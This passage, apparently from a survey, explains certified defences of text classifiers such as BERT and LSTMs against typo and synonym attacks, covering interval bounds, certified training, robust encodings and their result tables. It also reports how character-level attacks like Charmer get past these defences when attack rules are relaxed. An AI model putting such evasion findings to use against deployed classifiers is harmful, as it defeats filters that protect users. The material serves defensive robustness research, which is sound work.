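Exchanging the upper and lower limits gives the smallest weight.

Each rule returns an interval that contains every value the operation can produce from inputs within their limits. By induction, the final interval contains the score of every altered sentence. Once the boxes have been computed, finding this interval takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

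The proof succeeds if the lower limit on the correct label's score is above the upper limit on every other label's score. Computing limits on the margin directly can be more precise. If the correct label's score is 3h and another label's is 2h, for some internal value h in [1, 2], their intervals, [3, 6] and [2, 4], overlap, but the margin is 3h − 2h = h, which is at least 1.

### A two-word example

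Suppose the versions of "good film" have the following invented vectors.

| Version of "good" | Vector | Version of "film" | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) | film | (0.3, 0.1) |
| goood | (0.8, 0.4) | flim | (0.2, 0.3) |
| gopd | (0.6, 0.1) | fillm | (0.4, 0.2) |

The network adds the two word vectors to get (a, b). It then computes h₁ = ReLU(a − b) and h₂ = ReLU(b − 0.5), and its margin is 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.1.

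1. The box for "good" is [0.6, 1.0] × [0.1, 0.4], and the box for "film" is [0.2, 0.4] × [0.1, 0.3].
2. Adding them puts a in [0.8, 1.4] and b in [0.2, 0.7].
3. Then a − b lies in [0.1, 1.2] and b − 0.5 in [−0.3, 0.2], so h₁ lies in [0.1, 1.2] and h₂ in [0, 0.2].
4. The margin is at least 2 × 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1 and at most 2 × 1.2 − 0 + 0.1 = 2.5.

The lower limit is positive, so the classifier is right on all nine sentences. The lowest actual margin among them is 0.5, for "goood flim". The computed limit is lower because the box for "good" contains the point (0.6, 0.4), which is not the vector of any allowed spelling. It combines the first number of "gopd" with the second number of "goood".

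If the constant in the margin were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the lowest actual margin would be 0.3, but the computed lower bound would be −0.1. The proof would then fail, even though the classifier would still be right on every sentence.

### Why the limits become too wide

Intervals also lose precision because they do not record that two values depend on the same input. For example, x − x is always zero, but if x lies in [0.8, 1.3], the rule for linear layers treats the two copies of x as separate values and gives [0.8 − 1.3, 1.3 − 0.8] = [−0.5, 0.5].

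The same thing happens throughout a neural network, because many units in one layer receive the same inputs and the next layer adds and subtracts their outputs. Each layer starts from intervals that are already too wide, so the errors compound.

Attention is especially prone to this. Suppose two words have scores in [1, 2] and [0, 1]. Their softmax weights lie in [0.50, 0.88] and [0.12, 0.50]. The weights always add up to 1, so if both words carry the value 1, the attention layer outputs 1. Bounding each weight separately ignores this constraint and gives an output interval of [0.62, 1.38].

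### Training a network to have tight limits

Interval bounds can certify almost nothing about a normally trained network. After normal training, the convolutional network of Jia and colleagues classified 89% of IMDB reviews correctly, but the bounds certified only 0.1% of them as robust to synonym substitution.

Certified training makes the bounds part of the training objective. For each training text, it minimises

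(1 − κ) × the ordinary loss + κ × the upper limit on the loss over B(x),

where κ sets the balance between the two. The upper limit comes from the same four rules, so a computer can differentiate it and adjust the weights to lower it. Data augmentation, by contrast, improves only the loss on the altered copies it happens to draw. Certified training favours weights that make the network less sensitive to the edits and weights that make the intervals more precise.

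Jia and colleagues started training with each box shrunk to a point at the original word's vector, then gradually expanded it to full size. Using full boxes from the start lowered the convolutional network's certified accuracy by about five points. They also added a trainable layer that rearranged the word vectors before they drew the boxes, so that similar words fitted into smaller boxes. Without this layer, they could certify at most 52.2% of the reviews in their development set.

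The table shows results, in per cent, for 1,000 IMDB reviews. An LSTM is a recurrent network that multiplies its internal values by learned "gates" to control what information it keeps.

| Network | Certified accuracy, normal training | Certified accuracy, certified training | Attack accuracy, certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.8 | 68.9 | 70.5 |
| Convolutional | 0.1 | 74.2 | 75.0 |
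| LSTM | 0.0 | 63.0 | 64.7 |

The convolutional network's robust accuracy on these reviews must lie between 74.2% and 75.0%, a narrow range for such large perturbation sets. Computing the 1,000 certificates took five seconds, whereas the genetic attack took over three hours.

Certified training lowered standard accuracy from 89% to 81%. The certified network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it wider or deeper didn't help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long as in normal training.

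Certified training also worked with attention, at least in a small network. On SNLI, a network that used attention to compare the two sentences in each example reached 72.4% certified accuracy, compared with 1.4% after normal training.

The IMDB experiment is harder to compare with typo attacks because Jia and colleagues deleted from the reviews every word outside the synonym lists, which covered 50,000 words. They did this so that a network could not gain certified accuracy by relying on words the attacker was not allowed to change. A typo attacker can change nearly all of those words. Jia and colleagues say that interval bounds can in principle handle typos, but the boxes then have to contain many more vectors. The box for "movie", for example, would have to contain 182 instead of at most nine.

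### Scaling single edits to cover several

Using one box per word allows every word to change at once. If the attacker can edit only a limited number of words, the boxes include many sentences with too many edits. Huang and colleagues therefore used a simplex, a shape whose corners come from sentences with a single edit.

Join the vectors of all the words or characters in a sentence into one long vector x. Let p₁, …, p_M be the corresponding vectors for the M sentences with one substitution. For a budget of δ substitutions, the corners of the simplex are x and the points

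x + δ(p_m − x), for m = 1, …, M.

Scaling by δ is enough because substitutions at different positions change different parts of the vector, so their effects on it add up. A sentence with k substitutions, where k is at most δ, has the vector

x + the sum of its k differences (p_m − x) = (1 − k/δ)x + (1/δ) × the sum of its k scaled corners.

The weights on the right are never negative and add up to 1, so the point lies inside the simplex.

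A linear function on a simplex reaches its maximum and minimum at corners. The method can therefore run the first layer on each corner and keep the lowest and highest value of each output. Ordinary interval rules then bound the outputs of the later layers.

Suppose a unit in the first layer adds up contributions from ten words, and an edit to any one of them lowers the total by 1. If the attacker may make two edits, the ten boxes still allow a drop of 10, while the simplex gives the exact maximum of 2. The simplex is less accurate when edits have unequal effects. If a text has only two possible edits, which lower the total by 1.6 and 0.7, the simplex gives 2 × 1.6 = 3.2, while the boxes give the correct 2.3. The simplex is therefore the better choice for a small budget in a long text, but not when the attacker may edit every word.

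The intervals in later layers no longer reflect the edit budget. If two units depend on different parts of a text, the bounds for each unit allow for all the edits falling within its own part.

Huang and colleagues used these bounds in interval training, which gave 73.1% robust accuracy against character edits on SST, compared with 25.8% after adversarial training. The bounds certified a similar share of reviews using two passes through the network per review, whereas an exhaustive check could need 1.4 million passes.

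The bounds were very loose on networks trained in other ways, probably in part because the vectors of synonyms can be far apart, which makes the simplex large. Word vectors that place synonyms closer together raised the share of reviews the bounds could certify by up to 33 percentage points.

### Searching over some edits and bounding the rest

The simplex handles substitutions, but an insertion or deletion changes the number of characters and shifts all the later ones. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with a hybrid training method called A3T, which searches over some kinds of edit and bounds the others. For a combination of deletions and keyboard substitutions, it has three steps:

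1. Search for the most harmful ways to delete characters from the training text.
2. Draw a simplex around each resulting text to cover the allowed substitutions, and compute an upper limit on the loss.
3. Train on the highest of these limits.

The number from step 3 may be lower than the true worst case because the search missed a harmful deletion, or higher because the intervals were loose. A3T trains more robust networks, but it gives no certificates for them because this number does not bound the true worst case.

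The table shows the robust accuracy (%) of the A3T version that searched every option in step 1, under the restrictions that made exhaustive checking possible. Each attacker could also make keyboard substitutions.

| Texts and other edit | Normal training | HotFlip training | A3T |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, swaps | 60.1 | 84.9 | 86.8 |
| AG News, deletions | 62.5 | 82.7 | 86.2 |
| AG News, insertions | 59.0 | 82.6 | 86.5 |
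| SST-2, swaps | 23.0 | 34.8 | 48.7 or 38.7 |
| SST-2, deletions | 25.8 | 38.0 | 44.8 |
| SST-2, insertions | 24.4 | 33.4 | 55.2 |

The paper gives 48.7% for swaps on SST-2, but the gain beside this figure and the averages in the text fit 38.7%. A3T beat HotFlip training with either figure. The largest improvement was for insertions on SST-2, where robust accuracy was 22 points higher than with HotFlip training. Standard accuracy in that case was 71.6%, compared with 77.0% after normal training.

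Swaps don't change the length, so for them Zhang and colleagues could also try bounding both kinds of edit. On AG News, this worked as well as the hybrid. On SST-2, robust accuracy was 47.0%, but standard accuracy fell to 58.8%, compared with 70.2% for the hybrid. The bounds were apparently so loose that training against them made it hard for the network to learn the task.

### Reusing intermediate results in LSTMs

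The same researchers later developed ARC, a method for certifying LSTMs against edits that change a sentence's length (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2021, *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*). An LSTM processes one word at a time, so two altered sentences that begin with the same words leave it in the same state after those words. ARC computes that state only once.

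Suppose the attacker may delete stopwords. Let H(j, k) be a box that contains every state the LSTM can be in after the first j words of the original sentence, if the attacker has deleted exactly k of them. ARC computes H(j, k) as the smallest box that contains

- the states that result from reading word j, starting from H(j−1, k), and
- the states in H(j−1, k−1), if word j is a stopword and the attacker deletes it.

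If one word is deleted from "to the movie", the LSTM may have read only "to" or only "the" before it reaches "movie". ARC puts both states in one box and processes "movie" once for the whole box. Allowing synonyms or repeated words adds more states, which ARC handles the same way. For a fixed number of allowed edits, the computation grows in proportion to the length of the sentence.

ARC has to merge the LSTM's possible states, because each state is a vector and the most harmful one depends on the words still to come. It cannot keep only the partial sentence with the lowest total, as dynamic programming can for scores that link neighbouring words. Merging loses precision. For example, merging the intervals [1, 2] and [10, 12] gives [1, 12], which includes values that neither contained.

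The table shows results, in per cent, for LSTMs trained with ARC on SST-2. The attacker could make up to two edits of each kind.

| Edits | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting stopwords, synonyms | 82.5 | 72.5 | 77.0 |
| Repeating words, synonyms | 80.2 | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| Deleting stopwords, repeating words | 82.6 | 69.4 | 74.6 |

A normally trained LSTM had a standard accuracy of 84.6%, but its certified accuracy was below 5% in all three cases. When Zhang and colleagues let the attacker repeat five words and replace five others, some reviews had about 10¹⁰ versions. ARC still certified 41.7% of the test set, and checking all of it took less than four minutes.

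These edits change whole words, but the recurrence also works for an LSTM that reads characters. If each word may contain one typo, the recurrence would need only two boxes at each letter, one for the case where the typo hasn't been made yet and one for the case where it has. The two boxes would merge at the end of the word, because the attacker gets a new edit for the next one. This would take little computation, but each merge would widen the box.

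More precise bounds for LSTMs exist, but they take much longer to compute. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) explains that POPQORN, a method from 2019, encloses the products in an LSTM's gates between planes. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ARC on 100 reviews with up to three synonyms. For a normally trained LSTM, POPQORN certified 28% of the reviews and ARC 5%. For an LSTM trained with ARC, POPQORN certified 22% and crashed on 45%, while ARC certified 67%. POPQORN took 12.7 minutes per review and ARC 0.17 seconds. Training an LSTM to suit ARC's faster bounds thus led to more certified reviews than applying POPQORN's slower bounds to a normally trained LSTM.

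*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes another precise method, which tightens its bounds separately for each input it tries to certify.

### Linear bounds for transformers

Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, stack many layers of attention. In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed bounds for them that use linear functions instead of fixed limits. For each internal value, the method finds one linear function of the altered word vectors that never exceeds it and another that never falls below it. The two copies of x in the expression x − x then cancel, because they are the same function of the input.

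Products need an approximation, because xy is not linear. If x lies in [ℓ_x, u_x] and y in [ℓ_y, u_y], then (x − ℓ_x)(y − ℓ_y) and (x − ℓ_x)(u_y − y) are both at least zero. Multiplying out gives

ℓ_y x + ℓ_x y − ℓ_x ℓ_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + ℓ_x y − ℓ_x u_y.

Both outer expressions are linear in x and y. The method bounds a division by first bounding 1/y and then multiplying, which is enough to carry linear bounds through softmax.

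Shi and colleagues measured how far one word's vector could move in any direction without changing the predicted label. The table shows average results for ten Yelp reviews. The last column gives the distance to the nearest real word whose vector would change the label, so no correct method can certify a larger distance.

| Layers | Radius certified by intervals | Radius certified by linear bounds | Nearest harmful word |
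|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The networks were about equally robust to real word substitutions at every depth, but the radius that intervals could certify shrank by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer. Linear bounds did far better, yet the radius they certified still fell from about half of the possible radius to 7%. These transformers were trained normally, so certified training might have slowed the decline. Huang and colleagues had also expected interval bounds to be looser in deeper networks.

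Shi and colleagues altered at most two words per sentence in their experiments, far fewer than in an attack on every word. Their method saves time by assuming that few positions change. They also simplified one component of the transformers to make the bounds tighter. They did not try BERT, whose standard version has twelve layers, because they considered large pretrained models too hard to verify tightly.

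Bonaert and colleagues continued this work in 2021 with DeepT, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. A value x in [0.8, 1.3] becomes 1.05 + 0.25e, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly zero. Nonlinear operations add new unknowns, so the calculation slows down as it moves through the network. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook by Aws Albarghouthi, explains that verifiers use rules of thumb to remove some unknowns and limit their number. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models*, DeepT uses a variant called multi-norm zonotopes to certify larger radii for transformers.

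### Edits that change the number of tokens

One box per position is a poor fit for typos if the network reads individual characters. The attacker may replace any interior letter with any other, so the box for each interior letter has to contain the whole alphabet. Together, the boxes then allow every interior letter of the sentence to change at once, although the attacker may make only one edit per word. Insertions and deletions also shift the text that follows, by up to ten places in either direction if ten words each gain or lose a letter.

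A network that first turns each word into a single vector avoids both problems. Jia and colleagues point out that the boxes can be drawn after the network has processed each word separately, as long as it has not yet combined information from different words. For "movie", a computer would run this first stage on all 182 versions, including those with an extra or missing letter, and draw one box around the resulting vectors. The sentence still has the same number of words, so the rest of the method works unchanged. The weakness is the size of the boxes. The box for "best" would have to include "bust", and training would discourage the network from telling them apart.

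BERT and current language models have no such stage, because attention combines the fragments of different words from the first layer onwards. A misspelling that changes the number of tokens also shifts the position of every later token. Neither a box around each token nor a ball around each token's vector covers these changes. Later work on edit budgets handles insertions and deletions with Lipschitz bounds, which limit how much one edit can change the score, but the networks it covers are small and character-based.

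### Long texts in recent recurrent networks

Recent work has made progress on a different limit, the widening of intervals over long texts. State-space models such as Mamba are alternatives to transformers that read a text token by token and keep a state of fixed size. In the simplest case, each number h in the state changes according to

h ← ah + u,

where a lies between 0 and 1 and u depends on the current token. If a is fixed and edits can shift u by at most r in either direction, the half-width w of the interval for h changes according to w ← aw + r. It never exceeds r/(1 − a), however long the text is. With a = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the limit is 0.1.

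Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, prove that intervals lose no precision through repeated updates of this kind, even when a varies with the input. Intervals still lose precision when the network computes a and u from the tokens. Mamba uses updates of this kind, but other designs rotate the state at each step, and a rotated box only fits inside a larger box. In one of the paper's examples, the update shrinks every state to about 85% of its length, yet the box grows by a factor of 1.2 per step. If each input can vary by ε, no state can be more than 4.7ε from zero, but after 20 tokens the box extends to 93ε in each direction. In the LSTMs and similar networks that Xie and Alanwar trained, boxes reached their maximum size after a few dozen tokens.

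Xie and Alanwar also trained small networks to keep their certificates when any number of copies of an altered passage came before a document. On one task, a simplified recurrent network did this with standard accuracy above 80% in every training run, while Mamba's standard accuracy was below 78% in two of three runs.

*Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) uses a training penalty to keep the intervals from growing. In a linear state-space classifier, a matrix A updates the state. If the absolute values in each row of A add up to less than 1, the intervals' width stays bounded for texts of any length. For a classifier of toxic comments, the penalty raised the share of correctly classified examples that were certified from 41% to 59%.

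This condition is sufficient for certification but not necessary, although Thapliyal calls it the exact threshold. Suppose that at each step the first number in the state becomes twice the second plus an input, and the second becomes an input alone. The first row of A then adds up to 2, which violates the condition, but if each input can shift by up to r, the half-widths never exceed 3r.

In both papers, an attacker can shift the vector of every token, which could cover misspellings that remain single tokens. The number of tokens stays fixed, so the guarantees don't cover a typo that splits a word into three fragments.

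## Merging altered words before the model reads them

Interval bounds have to cover every spelling of a word because the network receives each one as a different input. Another kind of defence merges these spellings before they reach the network. If "moovie", "mvie" and "movie" all reach the classifier as "movie", the attacker gains nothing by choosing between them. Spelling correction is the most obvious way to do this.

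### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

In 2019, Pruthi and colleagues placed a word recogniser in front of the classifier. For each word, it receives the first letter, the last letter and how many times each letter appears in between. An LSTM that reads the sentence in both directions then predicts the intended word at each position. They trained it to restore the original words in film reviews with random typos.

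The recogniser can output only 10,000 words. For anything else it outputs an "unknown" symbol, which the system must replace. The table compares three replacements, with all figures in per cent. The word errors come from a separate test with a random typo in every word of four or more letters, except stopwords. The other columns give BERT's accuracy on film reviews.

| Replacement for an unknown word | Word errors | No edits | One edit | Two edits |
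|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no recogniser) | – | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| The word as typed | 10.2 | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Guess of a second recogniser with 78,470 words | 6.9 | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| The word "a" | 10.6 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

Replacing unknown words with "a" made the most word errors of the three but protected BERT best. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a quantity they call sensitivity. They alter one word of a sentence in every allowed way, run the recogniser on all the results, and compute

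sensitivity = number of different outputs / number of altered sentences,

averaged over many sentences. Suppose a corrector receives ten misspellings of "film" and returns "film" for seven, "firm" for two and "fill" for one. Its sensitivity is 0.3, and the attacker can choose between three inputs to the classifier. A corrector that returned "a" for all ten would get every word wrong, but its sensitivity would be 0.1 and the attacker would have no choice at all.

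For models such as BERT, the sensitivity was 30.3% when the recogniser passed on unknown words as typed, 14.7% when the second recogniser handled them, and 11.3% when they were replaced with "a".

These percentages can mislead when used to compare different kinds of edit. With "a" as the replacement, sensitivity was 17.5% for swaps and 0.8% for insertions, although swaps are harmless to this system. Swapping interior letters does not change the letter counts, so every swap produces the same output, and BERT's accuracy stayed at 88.3% under swaps. The 17.5% is one output divided by about six possible swaps. The figure for insertions is lower because there are many more possible insertions.

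### Why correction fails when every word may change

Jones and colleagues tested this defence in 2020 against an attacker who could edit every word. They replaced unknown words with "a" and trained a separate recogniser for each of six tasks. Average accuracy was 78.2% on unaltered text, eight points below BERT alone, and fell to 35.3% when they searched for damaging edits with a beam search. Because that search was limited, robust accuracy was probably lower.

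Even if the recogniser has low sensitivity for single words, many different sentences can reach the classifier, because the number of possible outputs multiplies with each word. If an attacker can get just two different outputs for each word of a 20-word sentence, there are about a million possible sentences. With three outputs per word, there are 3.5 billion. With an error rate of about 10% on random typos, the recogniser also gets roughly two words wrong in a 20-word sentence, and an attacker can look for the typos that cause the most damaging mistakes.

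*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* reports that Charmer, even when limited to one interior edit per word, fooled a BERT model protected by this recogniser on 70.3% of SST-2 sentences, with about two edits on average.

The recogniser's robustness is hard to verify because it uses context. A typo in one word can change how the recogniser corrects another, so a tester cannot list the possible outputs for each word separately and combine them. Jones and colleagues therefore gave up context and encoded every word on its own.

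### Giving many spellings one code

Their method, robust encodings, splits the classifier into two parts, f(x) = g(α(x)). The encoding α is fixed and works word by word:

α(x) = (π(x₁), π(x₂), …, π(x_L)).

The model g, which can be BERT or anything else, sees only the codes. To build π, Jones and colleagues did the following:

1. They took the 100,000 most frequent words from a large collection of American English (leaving out words missing from a standard set of word vectors).
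2. They linked two words if some string was an allowed version of both.
3. They grouped linked words into clusters and gave each cluster one code, its most frequent word. BERT therefore still receives ordinary English words.
4. They gave each string outside the vocabulary the code of the most frequent word it could be a typo of. If there was no such word, they used the symbol that stands for a hidden word in BERT's training.

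Finally, they trained BERT on the encoded training sentences in the normal way. The same encoding served all six tasks.

The simplest clusters are connected components, which put two words together whenever a chain of links joins them. Every allowed version z of a vocabulary word w then has the same code as w. If z is in the vocabulary, it is a version of both itself and w, so z and w are linked and share a cluster. If z is not in the vocabulary, it gets its code from some vocabulary word u that also has z as a typo, so u and w are linked and share a cluster too.

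This protection makes some real words harder to tell apart. "Bust" is a typo of "best", so the two words always share a code, and the classifier can distinguish them only by the rest of the sentence. Words that have no typo in common can also be merged if a chain of links connects them.

### Stability and fidelity

To merge fewer words, Jones and colleagues defined two objectives. Stability measures how little choice the attacker has. Let ρ(w) be the relative frequency of word w, and let B_π(w) be the set of codes that its allowed versions can have. For a clustering C,

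Stab(C) = −Σ ρ(w) |B_π(w)|.

This is the negative of the average number of codes per word. It is highest, at −1, when every word has exactly one code.

Fidelity measures how well the codes preserve the differences between words. Give each word a vector v_w with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, and let μ be the average of the vectors in its cluster, weighted by frequency. Then

Fid(C) = −Σ ρ(w) ‖v_w − μ‖².

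The formula is simpler when worked out one cluster at a time. If the word frequencies ρ(w) in a cluster add up to W and their squares add up to Q, the squared distance for word w is 1 − 2ρ(w)/W + Q/W². Multiplying this by ρ(w) and summing over the cluster gives a penalty of W − Q/W. For a cluster of two words with frequencies a and b, the penalty is 2ab/(a + b).

Merging a rare word with a common one therefore adds only a small penalty, less than twice the rare word's frequency, while merging two common words adds a large one. The classifier will learn to treat a shared code like the more common word, so it loses accuracy mostly on sentences that contain the rarer one.

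The combined objective is

Φ(C) = γ Fid(C) + (1 − γ) Stab(C),

with γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 0, only stability counts and the result is the connected components. At γ = 1, every word keeps its own code. Jones and colleagues write in places that they minimise Φ, but both terms are penalties with a minus sign, so a good clustering makes Φ large.

Finding the best clustering of 100,000 words exactly would take too long, so they used agglomerative clustering, a greedy method. It starts with every word in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two linked clusters whose union raises Φ most, stopping when no merger raises Φ. They set γ to 0.3, which gave the highest robust accuracy on SST-2 development data.

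### Five words beginning with "a" and ending with "t"

Jones and colleagues illustrate the problem with "at", "aunt", "abet", "about" and "abrupt". Under the rule of one interior edit, there are five links:

| Linked words | A typo they share |
|---|---|
| at, aunt | aut |
| at, abet | aet |
| aunt, abet | abnt |
| abet, about | abot |
| about, abrupt | abrut |

"At" and "about" have no typo in common, but "abet" connects them, so all five words belong to one connected component.

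Suppose that, among these five words, "at" makes up 60% of occurrences, "about" 30%, "aunt" 5%, "abrupt" 4% and "abet" 1%. If each word has its own code, every shared typo gets the code of the more common word. "At" and "about" can then each produce only one code. "Aunt" can produce two, because "aut" counts as "at", and so can "abrupt", because "abrut" counts as "about". "Abet" can produce four, its own and those of "at", "aunt" and "about". The table follows the algorithm at γ = 0.3 and includes the connected component for comparison.

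| Clusters | Average codes per word | Fidelity penalty | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five separate words | 1.12 | 0 | −0.784 |
| "at" joins "aunt" | 1.06 | 0.092 | −0.770 |
| "about" joins "abrupt" | 1.02 | 0.163 | −0.763 |
| "abet" joins "about" and "abrupt" | 1.01 | 0.180 | −0.761 |
| All five together | 1.00 | 0.546 | −0.864 |

The algorithm stops at the fourth row because merging the last two clusters would make only "abet" more stable and would erase the difference between "at" and "about". In the final clustering, every version of "at" and "aunt" reaches the classifier as "at", and every version of "about" and "abrupt" as "about". Only "abet" still gives the attacker a choice, since "aet" becomes "at" and "abot" becomes "about".

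At γ = 0.3, merging two single words always raises Φ if it removes one of the rarer word's codes. Removing the code adds 0.7b to Φ, where b is the rarer word's frequency, while the fidelity penalty subtracts less than 0.3 × 2b = 0.6b. The method therefore still merges many words that share typos, but unlike connected components, it can cut chains in which a rare word joins common ones.

### Checking every altered sentence after all

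Because π treats each word separately, the set of codes that can reach the classifier is again a product:

B_α(x) = B_π(x₁) × B_π(x₂) × … × B_π(x_L).

The number of encoded sentences is a product with one factor per word, as is the size of the perturbation set B(x). Most of the factors are 1 for the encoded sentences, while nearly all are at least 78 for B(x). Suppose each word in a 20-word sentence has 182 versions, and that these versions map to one code for 17 of the words, two codes for two words and three codes for the remaining word. A computer looks up the codes of 3,640 spellings and then runs the classifier on 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 encoded sentences, which cover all 1.6 × 10⁴⁵ altered sentences.

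Unlike interval bounds, this check is exact. It also places no conditions on the network, so it works for BERT. Jones and colleagues skipped the check only for sentences with more than 10,000 encodings (0.009% of test examples) and counted those as errors.

The next table gives their results for agglomerative clusters, in per cent. "One encoding" is the share of test examples for which all altered versions have the same encoding, so no typo attack can change the prediction. The last column is the word recogniser's accuracy under the beam search.

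| Task | One encoding | Standard, BERT alone | Standard, encoded | Robust, encoded | Recogniser under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 66 | 93.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 53.2 |
| MRPC (same meaning) | 50 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 80.9 | 30.1 |
| QQP (same question) | 63 | 91.3 | 85.0 | 81.4 | 52.0 |
| MNLI (inference) | 35 | 84.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 | 23.0 |
| QNLI (question and answer) | 37 | 88.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 | 32.3 |
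| RTE (inference) | 25 | 71.1 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 21.3 |
| Average | 46 | 86.2 | 76.1 | 71.3 | 35.3 |

The average robust accuracy of 71.3% holds against every allowed combination of typos, including on SST-2, where a sentence has 10⁹⁷ altered versions on average. This average accuracy is 36 points higher than the recogniser's accuracy against a weak search.

Encoding lowers average accuracy on correctly spelt text by 10.1 points, and attacks then remove only another 4.8 points. The largest losses are on MNLI, QNLI and RTE, where the task is to decide whether one text supports or answers another. The correct label can depend on a single word, so merging words does more harm than in a film review with several clues to its sentiment. Robust accuracy on RTE is 49.8%, which is no better than guessing between its two labels.

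SST-2 has the largest share of examples with one encoding, probably in part because it is the only task where each input is a single text. The other five use pairs of texts, which give the attacker more words to edit.

Connected components gave average accuracies of 72.7% standard and 70.0% robust, but only 62% of examples had a single encoding across all their altered versions. The proof that all versions of a word share an encoding applies only to words in the vocabulary. Typos of a rare name outside the vocabulary can fall into different clusters.

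The product also helps explain why editing four words did as much damage as editing all of them. Most examples in SST-2 and RTE had fewer than nine encodings. Four words with two possible codes each would give 16, so in these examples the attacker can change the codes of at most three words, and editing the others has no effect.

On SST-2, the encodings did better against edits to every word (80.7%) than the recogniser did in 2019 against a single edit (75.0%). The comparison is inexact because Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on whole sentences only, and their model started from a standard accuracy of 90.3%, compared with 93.8% in the encodings experiment.

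### Attacks outside the assumed rules

The guarantee covers only B(x). In 2024, *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* tested how much the defence depends on each rule. It trained BERT on SST-2 with agglomerative clusters and attacked the model with Charmer, first under all five rules and then with one removed at a time.

| Rule removed | Success against robust encodings | Success against the recogniser |
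|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 70.3% |
| Leave words under four letters alone | 1.0% | 74.6% |
| Edit each word only once | 5.5% | 74.1% |
| Keep the last letter | 71.7% | 93.9% |
| Keep the first letter | 88.9% | 98.6% |
| Use only lowercase letters | 98.1% | 99.2% |

With no rules, Charmer succeeded on every sentence against both defences. The researchers conclude that such defences give a false sense of robustness and consider adversarial training more promising.

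The table shows only that robust encodings stopped nearly all attacks under the original rules, as the exact check predicts, and coped well with repeated edits to one word. A defender who expects other characters could build the encoding for a larger perturbation set. The encoder could easily handle punctuation inside words by deleting it. Allowing edits to the first letter would link many more words and so lower standard accuracy. Inserted spaces are harder to cover because they change the number of words, so the set of sentences is no longer a simple product.

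A spammer can ignore the rules that a research paper sets for attacks. Readers cope less well with changes to a word's first letter, but they have little trouble with a stray space or capital letter.

### Scrambled letters

Encoding has much smaller drawbacks when the attacker can only rearrange the interior letters of each word. Against this attack, Jones and colleagues gave each word a code made of its first letter, its interior letters in alphabetical order, and its last letter. "Salt" and "slat" both become s-al-t. Rearranging the interior letters never changes the code, even for words outside the vocabulary, so every altered version of a sentence has the same encoding as the original.

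Standard, attack and robust accuracy are therefore equal, averaging 81.4%, which is 4.8 points below BERT's standard accuracy on unaltered text. The loss was only 0.6 points on SST-2 but 9.7 on RTE.

If one rearrangement turns a first word into a second, and another turns the second into a third, then a single rearrangement turns the first into the third. Clusters based on rearrangements therefore contain only words that the attacker could already turn into one another directly. With single edits, however, two in a row can produce a word that one cannot, so clusters can grow along chains such as "at", "abet", "about".

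### Why synonyms are harder to merge

Chains are a much bigger problem for synonyms. Jia and colleagues considered giving all neighbouring words the same representation, which would have made their interval bounds unnecessary. But following every chain of neighbours in their 50,000-word vocabulary would have put 19,122 words into one class, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible", making this approach unusable for sentiment classification.

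The neighbours came from word vectors designed to keep opposites apart, but a chain of small changes in meaning can still lead from a word to its opposite.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*, avoided the giant class by not following chains of synonyms to the end. Their method goes through the vocabulary from the most frequent word to the least and considers up to ten synonyms of each within a fixed distance. A word without a code gets the code of its closest synonym that has one, or becomes its own code if none does. The method then gives the same code to any of the word's synonyms that still lack one.

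With this encoding, BERT's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews was 89.5%, compared with 92.3% after normal training. Under each of three synonym attacks it was 89.3%, while the normally trained model's accuracy fell to between 24.5% and 40.7%. A convolutional network using the encoding was more accurate on unaltered reviews than one trained with interval bounds (86.8% against 78.6%), but the interval-trained network did better against two of the three attacks.

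These results come from attacks and are not guarantees. Two synonyms near the edge of a cluster can have different codes, which leaves the attacker some choice. A tester could count the codes for each word, as with typos, but in a review of several hundred words, even a small share of words with two codes would produce too many combinations to check. Accuracy under attack also depends on the order of the vocabulary, and was much lower when Wang and colleagues shuffled it.

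### Learned encoders that tolerate typos

Later encoders learn similar representations for similar spellings, to keep more of the original meaning. None of the later encoders described here guarantees a correct prediction for all of B(x).

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) replaced BERT's tokeniser and its table of token vectors with a network that reads characters. The network was trained on 64,000 sentences from books, many with typos, to produce the vectors that BERT would have received for the clean sentence. The rest of BERT needed no retraining, even if it had already been trained for a task on clean text.

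The table compares it with agglomerative clusters on 500 texts from each dataset. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent on unaltered text, under attack, and under an attack that could also add or remove spaces.

| Texts | BERT alone | Robust encodings | MockingBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.0 / 60.6 / 58.6 | 78.6 / 72.0 / 53.8 | 86.8 / 70.6 / 69.0 |
| SST-2 | 91.4 / 42.2 / 38.8 | 75.8 / 72.6 / 33.8 | 86.2 / 57.0 / 56.8 |
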